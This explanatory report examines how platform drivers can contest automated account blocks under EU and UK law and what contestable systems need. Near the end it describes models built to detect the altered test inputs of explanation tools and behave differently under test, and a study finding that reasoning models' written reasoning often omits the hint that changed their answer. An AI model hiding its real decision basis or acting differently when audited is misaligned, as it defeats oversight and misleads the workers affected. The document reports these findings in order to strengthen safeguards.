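Reviews can matter a lot. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites these figures in support of the directive. The survey relied on workers' own accounts and came from a different legal system, but if the share of mistakes in Europe is even half as large, many drivers would benefit from a quick review.

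The deadline for correcting an unlawful decision could pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. The platform must correct the decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which on a literal reading means the original decision. If it closes an account on 1 March and the driver requests a review on 12 March, the platform may reply as late as 26 March, but its deadline for correcting the mistake passed on 15 March. National legislators could avoid this by counting the two weeks from the driver's request.

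### Self-employed drivers and their representatives

Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed, but Article 11 excludes anyone who is also a "business user" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. A business user is, roughly, someone who offers services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. The six drivers whom the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found to be self-employed in January 2026 seem to qualify, so the directive might not entitle drivers like them to written reasons or a review.

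Uber drivers would have a good argument that Article 11 protects them because they are not business users, whom it excludes. The 2019 regulation applies only to online intermediaries, and in 2017 the CJEU held in a Spanish case that Uber was providing a transport service. But that case concerned non-professional drivers, and the CJEU later treated an app that only connected licensed taxi drivers with passengers differently. The exclusion may therefore apply to some taxi platforms and not to others.

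Business users do have rights under the 2019 regulation. A platform must give them reasons when it restricts or suspends their account, and usually 30 days' notice before terminating it. But the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposed package of changes to EU data law, would repeal that regulation, according to the full title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Unless transitional rules keep the relevant articles in force, some self-employed drivers could end up with neither set of rights.

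The directive helps unions considerably. Platforms must give workers' representatives detailed information about their automated systems before using them, along with the data protection impact assessment. They must also consult the representatives about substantial changes to the systems. A union may bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if the platform has more than 250 workers in the country. At least every two years, platforms must involve the representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers, including whether workers receive equal treatment. Such an evaluation might have revealed that Deliveroo's ranking penalised strikers before the company stopped using it.

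Representatives of self-employed workers have fewer rights. Article 15 lets them obtain the information and request reviews to protect workers' personal data, but it does not let them take part in consultation. They have these rights only where national law or practice provides for such representatives.

Two other articles could help organisations like Worker Info Exchange, which many platforms refused to deal with. Article 9(6) requires a platform to send a worker's data, including ratings and reviews, directly to a third party if the worker asks. Article 19 lets organisations with a legitimate interest in defending workers' rights go to court on workers' behalf, in accordance with national law.

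Article 21 of the directive requires states to let judges order platforms to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. That would have helped the Amsterdam drivers in 2021, when only Uber knew how its risk team worked. But the directive shifts the burden of proof to the platform only in disputes about employment status and about dismissals in retaliation for using rights under the directive. It does not generally make the platform prove that an automated decision was lawful.

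### Only four countries were ready

A directive instructs EU member states to pass laws, and a worker generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. The states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery, drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

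The Netherlands is not one of the four, so a driver who loses his account in Amsterdam this month still has to rely on the GDPR. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, saw an "urgent need for action" and had called on the government to present a bill before the deadline.

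The Commission can take states that miss the deadline to the CJEU, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. The deadline for that directive had passed in December 2021, so the threat of a fine may not make states act much sooner.

### What the AI Act adds

Many of the systems that employers and platforms use to manage people count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. These include AI that helps decide on promotion or termination, allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates performance.

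If an organisation bases a decision on the output of such a system, Article 86 lets the affected person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human approved the result. But the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, so the dispute over temporary blocks and fares could start again. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

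Article 86 sets no deadline and includes no right to a review. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. A courier in Estonia will therefore usually do better relying on the national law that implements Article 11 of the directive. Article 86 is more useful to people the directive leaves out, such as a warehouse employee whose shifts an AI system assigns, or a self-employed driver who counts as a business user.

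Simple software may fall outside the Act, because the recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. The cancellation rule that flagged one of the Amsterdam drivers sounds like something a person wrote, so the Act may not cover it. A model that had learned to predict fraud from past cases would count as AI, although both kinds of software can lead to a driver losing his account.

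Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assign competent people to oversee them and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. A compromise text from May 2026 proposes delaying them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, partly because technical standards and guidance are late, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. If that date is adopted, workers probably can't use Article 86 until then either, because it depends on the high-risk category.

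### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs.

The Commission proposed to turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. The conditions would still be a contract, a law or explicit consent, and people could still ask for human intervention. But PPC Land points out that a company could rely on its contract even if a human could have made the decision.

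This change has a sensible case behind it. With enough staff, humans could make almost any decision, so if that alone made automation unnecessary, companies could hardly ever use the contract exception. An online lender that answers thousands of applications a day needs to know whether it may use software. The Commission estimates that the Omnibus could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but this figure covers the whole package, so it is weak support for changing Article 22.

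Critics object that the change would remove a useful check on companies that could afford human reviewers but prefer not to pay for them. More than 100 civil society organisations called the Omnibus "an attempt to covertly dismantle Europe's strongest protections against digital threats". That criticism covers the whole package and exaggerates the effect on Article 22, whose safeguards would remain. Still, the drivers' experience partly supports the critics. Uber formally had an appeals process for years, but several drivers never got a human to explain what they had done wrong.

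By March 2026 the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The states agreed their negotiating position in October, and the European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. If the change stays out of the final text, Article 22 will keep its present wording. The Swedish employers' federation complains in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus has taken a step in completely the wrong direction because the states are backing away from simplification. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises the states for protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection.

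### How would the Uber cases have ended under the Omnibus?

In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's unions, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposal to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes their results.

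Of the courts' findings, the 2021 finding that the drivers had not abused their data rights is the one most likely to have been different under the Omnibus, which would let companies resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers acknowledged such purposes but also wanted to check their data, so the result would have depended on how the court treated mixed motives.

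This limit on access requests is separate from the change to Article 22, and EDRi did not list it among the changes that the member states had dropped. The limit may be the greater threat to workers. Without access requests, the Oxford researchers could not have done their pay study, and most drivers would never learn enough to bring a claim under Article 22.

If the Omnibus had applied in 2023, the Court of Appeal could still have found in the deactivation case that Uber's human review was merely symbolic, because the Omnibus does not change that test. The three drivers would still have been entitled to an explanation. But Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that Uber would have had a stronger defence of the decisions themselves. It could have said that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though an employee could have done the same work.

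The same argument would have helped Uber against the €825 million fine, at least for the temporary fraud blocks, where it could cite the need to act quickly. It would be less convincing for drivers whom the software removed permanently over low ratings, because ratings build up over many trips and there is usually time for someone to look at the file. The finding that Uber told drivers too little about its automated decisions would probably have stood, because it rests on Article 13.

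The Court of Appeal's finding that fares significantly affect drivers would also have stayed the same. In the pending claim over dynamic pay, Uber would no longer have to explain why people could not set the fares, but the claimants could still point to its old formula, based on time and distance, as a less intrusive alternative.

### What the UK's new law means for British drivers

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests. It needs a contract, a law or consent only if the decision uses particularly sensitive data, and then it must meet further conditions. Uber can therefore block a London driver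 automatically over suspicious cancellations without relying on an old exception. A face check like the one Manjang failed probably still falls under the stricter rules, because it uses biometric data.

In return, the company must tell the driver about the decision and let him respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The duty to tell him goes slightly beyond Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR, but the Act does not explicitly require the company to give him specific reasons.

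These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not specify what authority or information a reviewer needs, or how long they should spend on a case. Ministers can decide by regulation which kinds of involvement count, so the UK could adopt something like the Amsterdam test or a much weaker one.

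A wrongly blocked driver probably cares more about getting his account back than about which exception the company relied on, and this is one defence of the Act. But a prohibition also protects drivers who do not know they can ask for human intervention.

British drivers can't use the Platform Work Directive, which covers only work performed in the EU. UK courts also don't have to follow the CJEU's rulings on credit scores and explanations, though they may consider them. EU law may still help drivers who sue in Amsterdam, because the GDPR covers the activities of a company's EU office even when the drivers work elsewhere. The collective claim over dynamic pay includes UK drivers, but Uber may dispute how far its Dutch company is responsible for their data.

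A new treaty could also help eventually. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization's annual conference adopted a convention on platform work, but it would bind the UK only if the UK ratified it. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* criticises the convention's wording on automated decisions as vague in places.

### Which gaps do the laws close?

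The column on the Omnibus shows the Commission's original proposal, not the member states' later drafts.

| Gap | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | Digital Omnibus | UK Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights end once a human is involved | Largely closed: covers software that only supports a decision | Closed for explanations of high-risk AI | Unchanged | Remains: safeguards end if human involvement is meaningful |
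| Doubt over which decisions are significant | Mostly closed: lists pay, assignments and account blocks | Remains | Unchanged | Remains, but ministers can make regulations |
| No reasons unless the worker asks | Closed for blocks and refused pay, except for business users | Remains: explanation on request | Unchanged | Partly closed: company must tell the worker about the decision |
| Weak collective rights | Largely closed for employees, partly for the self-employed | Employers must inform representatives | Could make it harder to collect data for joint claims | Remains |
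| Slow remedies | Reply within two weeks, except for business users | No deadline for explanations | Could cause more disputes over access | No fixed deadline for human intervention |

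## What must an automated system record and allow if its decisions are to be contestable?

The laws described so far give drivers rights, but mostly leave platforms to build systems in which drivers can use them. No court has listed what such a system needs, but the cases suggest a list, because workers who struggled to contest a decision usually lacked something specific that the platform could have kept or done.

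| Requirement | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A record of the data, the rule or model version, and the threshold behind each decision | Uber's files had no number linking a payment to a trip, so researchers had to match them by timestamp |
| A notice that names the evidence | Three of the four deactivated drivers in Amsterdam got a message with no details of the breach |
| The worker's own values | Pa Edrissa Manjang learned that his photos did not match, but not how they had scored |
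| A reviewer with the information and power to reverse the decision | Uber could not show that its team in Kraków had influenced the outcome |
| No loss of income before the review, except in defined emergencies | Uber's software blocked drivers before anyone had opened their files |
| Figures on reversals that outsiders can check | Uber gave the Court of Appeal no figures on blocked drivers its team had spoken to before deciding |

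Parts of this list are already law in some places. The Platform Work Directive, for example, requires written reasons and a human decision when a platform closes an account. The requirement for a human decision goes further than the GDPR, which allows a platform that can rely on its contract to block a driver first and offer human review afterwards.

Most of the other requirements depend on the record, which has to include old versions of any model that the platform has since retrained. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes that companies keep logs for three years and let people test the version used to decide their case. A missing version should count against the company. Keeping everyone's location data for three years would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's limits on storage, but a platform could keep only the data it used in decisions that went against someone.

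*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig work in India, sketches a notice called a "Deactivation Card". It names the policy the worker allegedly broke, shows the timestamped evidence, and has an appeal button on the same screen. After appealing, the worker can see the date by which the platform will decide. The example card identifies an order and shows the selfie that failed the check at 14:22. With such a card, Manjang could have checked whether his photo was badly lit.

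A defined emergency might be a passenger's report of an assault, or signs that someone other than the account holder is driving. Suspected detours would not normally qualify, because the platform can recover the money later. Where the Platform Work Directive applies, a human has to make even the emergency decision, so the exception would let that person act after a brief review and investigate afterwards. If the suspicion proves wrong, the platform should compensate the driver for lost earnings, which are hard to calculate for someone without fixed hours. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that helps American labour organisers estimate these losses for appeals, in the few places where the law protects drivers against unfair deactivation.

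Reversal rates are easy to misread. Suppose a platform blocks 1,000 drivers, 50 of them appeal and 20 rightly win. The platform can report that it reverses only 2 per cent of its blocks, while a union can report that 40 per cent of appeals succeed. The software was wrong about 20 drivers if the 950 who did not appeal were all fraudsters, but about 400 if they were innocent as often as those who appealed. An auditor could estimate the number by re-examining a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed.

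Some innocent people don't appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey of social media users in which 245 had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others thought they would get no response.

### Following the second-hand phone

The driver with the second-hand phone scored 0.65, when 0.6 was enough for a block, and would have scored 0.45 without the mistaken device match. In a system that met these requirements, his case might go like this:

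1. The software calculates the score and saves his three ratings, the data behind each, the version of the formula and the threshold. The data include the date on which a blocked account last used his phone, 3 March.
2. Nothing suggests a danger to passengers, so the software sends the case to a reviewer and leaves his account open.
3. The platform sends him his ratings, tells him about the match of 3 March and gives him a week to reply. He sees a 1 where he expected a 0, and sends a receipt showing that he bought the phone on 10 March.
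4. The reviewer checks the log-ins and finds that the other account stopped using the phone a week before he started. She corrects the rating to 0, runs the same version again and gets 0.45.
5. The platform keeps his account open and removes the flag, so that it cannot raise his next score.

The reviewer could have found the mistake without his reply, because the log-in dates were in the file. This matters if he paid cash and has no receipt. But if the software had saved only "shared device: yes", she would have had nothing to check, and he would not have known which phone or date to ask about.

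The error could also recur after the decision is corrected. If the matching program runs every night and nobody has corrected its data, it will find the same blocked account again. Or the reviewer might accept the receipt but decide that the driver's location rating looks suspicious. That would be a new accusation, and he would need another chance to answer.

The driver may also be right about the phone and still lose his account. If his location rating were 0.9 instead of 0.6, he would score 0.45 for location and 0.15 for cancellations, a total of exactly 0.6 even without a device match. To keep his account, he would have to find a mistake in the location data too. If the platform answered only the objection he had raised, he would not learn this until after the review.

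In the third step, the platform shows him its data instead of telling him what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) illustrates the advantage with Aisha, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank would do better to ask her whether its data are correct and run the application again if they are not.

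### What researchers ask for beyond the rulings

Legal scholars and computer scientists were already working on such systems before the drivers went to court. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argued that companies should make contestability a requirement at each stage of a system's life. He warned that people may lack the information they need to ask for human intervention, a problem the Amsterdam drivers faced two years later, and that the humans who intervene may bring biases of their own.

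In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) describe two ways in which laws granting a right to contest can differ. A law can set the procedure in advance, including deadlines and forms, or grant the right and leave the details to others. It can also specify the grounds on which a decision is wrong, or regulate only the procedure. Article 22(3) of the GDPR leaves the details open, whereas the Platform Work Directive gives platforms two weeks to reply. Neither specifies how many cancellations amount to fraud, so a driver can get a prompt review and still lose because the platform has defined fraud very broadly.

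Alfrink and colleagues combined this literature into a design framework. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), it includes safeguards built into the software, explanations, requests for human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system. A follow-up study, *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), acknowledged that nobody had validated the framework and that practitioners lacked examples they could readily apply. The court cases provide some examples, mostly of practices to avoid.

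The researchers and the courts both want a reviewer who can change the outcome, and both treat the explanation as a means of contesting the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that the company must not be able to withdraw reviewers' access to the record, and that the person should get an answer within a set time. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* would also make the operator prove that its decision was fair. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal shifted only part of that burden to the operator, since drivers still had to make a credible initial case.

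Stewart goes furthest beyond the rulings by proposing a right to test the system. A person could submit altered versions of their own data and see whether the result changes. Unlike with the counterfactuals the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the person chooses what to change. The driver could ask what happens without the device match, even if the platform would prefer to focus on his cancellations.

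To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, 120 of which had ended. People who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 per cent), and those without it in 1 of 11 (9 per cent). Four of the people without evidence had received detailed explanations and still lost. The Uber driver who learned which rule had flagged him, but not its threshold, was in a similar position.

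These figures exaggerate what access to evidence can do. Lawyers tend to drop cases they cannot prove, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also coded all the cases alone. He counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the software, so that category partly measures how good their case was. The number of people who lost without evidence is also uncertain, because one of his tables has 10 and another 12. He accepts that the data cannot show that access causes success.

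### Can a learned model meet the standard?

A formula with three weights is easy to explain because somebody wrote it. A learned model is built from patterns in past cases and may combine hundreds of factors, so the effect of a cancellation depends on everything else about the driver. A platform that uses such a model can still meet much of the list. It can save the model and the data, show the driver his values, correct a mistake and run the model again, but it has much more trouble explaining why the model reached its result.

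Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision. One of them, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of the driver's data, for example with a few more cancellations or a better location rating, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and presents the weights as the explanation. But the weights describe this sum rather than the model itself, and the sum approximates the model only for cases close to the driver's.

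An attribution can be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), a paper about two popular attribution methods, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when they judged real people but followed a harmless rule when they detected the artificial copies that these methods create. The explanations could then present the harmless rule as the reason for a decision. A counterfactual, by contrast, is true of the model if the company has run the version that made the decision, although it doesn't show how the model reached that decision.

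Few platforms would make their software behave differently during a test, but a driver has no way to tell if one did. Stewart compares the danger to cheating in emissions tests and proposes that regulators run unannounced tests of their own. Companies would also have to log whether their software treats a test differently from a real case.

Even a faithful explanation may not get a decision reversed. Suppose an attribution indicates that completing more trips raised a driver's fraud score, which seems absurd. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that such a conflict with common sense, even if common sense is right, shows at most that the model errs somewhere among similar cases. Most models do, so the platform could admit this and still keep the driver blocked. The absurd attribution might well be enough to get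 the decision reviewed, though, because Huang and Grote set a lower bar for evidence that should trigger a review than for evidence that should overturn the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- The company had wrong data about the person, and the correct data would have led to a different decision.
- The person can supply a relevant fact that the model did not consider, such as a concert that explains a run of cancelled trips.
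- Other models that are just as good would have decided differently.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a platform could train 100 models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual drivers. If 70 of them would block a certain driver and 30 would clear him, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about him. The chance is 30 per cent if his data justify blocking him and 70 per cent if they justify clearing him. This assumes that his data are correct and that the platform had no reason to prefer the model it used.

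This would be a strong reason not to close his account without further evidence, though it would not prove his innocence. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have a right to such information under the GDPR, because they need it to contest a decision. No ruling described so far has recognised such a right, and the CJEU did not even require Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula. The proposal would also cost platforms money, since they would have to train and check many models to use one. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't give people enough information to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision.

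A driver can contest a mistake like the device match even when the model is complex, because he can point to the wrong entry and the platform can correct it and rerun the model. Complexity becomes a serious obstacle when all the data are correct and the driver disputes what the model concluded from them. If the model were a simple formula, he and the reviewer could inspect every step, and might find that it treats two innocent habits as suspicious when they occur together.

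### Can a language model write the reasons?

A platform could use a language model to turn the record of a decision into a readable letter. This is fairly safe because a reviewer can check the letter against the record. It is riskier if a language model also made the decision about the driver, because the model's own explanation may then be the platform's only account of the reasons.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. These percentages will not carry over to a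 platform, because newer models have replaced both and the test used exam questions rather than fraud files. But the results show that a model can write a fluent explanation that omits what determined its answer.

In its draft guidance, the Dutch data protection authority does not accept a language model's own account as an explanation, and this experiment supports that position. A reviewer can still test the account. If the model wrote that it had blocked the driver over a shared phone, the reviewer could delete the phone match and run the model again several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the model still blocked the driver every time, the shared phone was not decisive.

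### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

All these safeguards rely at some point on an employee noticing that the software is wrong. The best-known experiments on this come from other kinds of work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

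The radiologists were qualified, had the images in front of them and were free to disagree. A fraud analyst in the same position would meet much of what European regulators ask of a reviewer, but she might still miss most of the software's mistakes. She may do better than the radiologists, because she can check a log-in date more objectively than they can judge a shadow.

Showing someone how the software works might not help them correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw how the model calculated its price were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, seemingly because they had too much information to take in.

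More facts about the case can help a reviewer where more detail about the algorithm cannot. The consultation version of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse worker whom software flags as an underperformer for clocking in late, although he had been at the dentist. A reviewer with access to his calendar would see why he was late.

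A platform could therefore give the reviewer the trip records and have her write down her judgement before she sees the score. It could also mix in old cases with known errors to see how many she catches. If she clears only 10 of 40 drivers whom the platform knows to be honest, the platform has a problem that her job title and training certificates would not reveal. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for this kind of continuous assessment and warns that unchecked human oversight could make matters worse for the people affected.

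### Who pays, and who benefits?

An article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, warns that human review could be far too much work for any team. Suppose software flags 10,000 drivers' accounts a month, and an employee paid €30 an hour spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take about 3,300 hours and cost €100,000. If 5 per cent of the flagged drivers are honest, and an automatic block would cost each of them four days' work at €150 a day, they would lose €300,000 in total. If only 1 per cent are honest, they would lose €60,000, which is less than the cost of the reviews.

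Whether reviewing every flag is worthwhile depends on how accurate the software is. Either way, the platform pays for the review, while drivers would bear most of the loss without it, so the platform has little financial reason to provide one unless the law requires it. Software can also help select which decisions a human should review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a system that runs two extra queries on each decision. If traits linked to a protected group may have been decisive in a rejection, the system sends it to a human before it becomes final.

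A right to test the software is more likely to help fraudsters than a written explanation is. Stewart would allow 50 queries, but a fraudster could work out the three-factor formula with only three. Each query would set one rating to 1 and the others to 0, so the score would equal that rating's weight. Huang and Grote add that repeated queries may expose sensitive information. For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests. This restriction would matter little to the driver with the second-hand phone, because he needs only one rerun with the corrected rating, and his union's representative could confirm that the platform had done it.

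These measures don't help much against a bad rule. Deliveroo could have given a striking rider a full record, a clear notice and a careful reviewer, but these would only have confirmed that he had missed his session. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately judge a decision by the company's own principles, so their method cannot show that a principle is itself unfair. Riders needed discrimination law and a union to do that. Individual appeals can still help expose bad rules if the platform counts the appeals against each rule and publishes the totals. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on government systems, similarly notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many others. If 300 riders a month contest penalties for days when they were ill, the problem is probably the rule rather than their records.

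People may also find these rights too hard to use. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's software rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the prediction probably doesn't fit him. To object, he has to know how the software made its prediction and connect that to his diet and his illness. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the system and help people decide what to ask. A union could do this for drivers, though many drivers don't have one.

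A platform can use one successful appeal to find and correct similar errors. Once a driver has shown that a second-hand phone caused a false match, the platform can search its records for every account it flagged for the same reason, compare the log-in dates and correct the ratings of drivers who never appealed.
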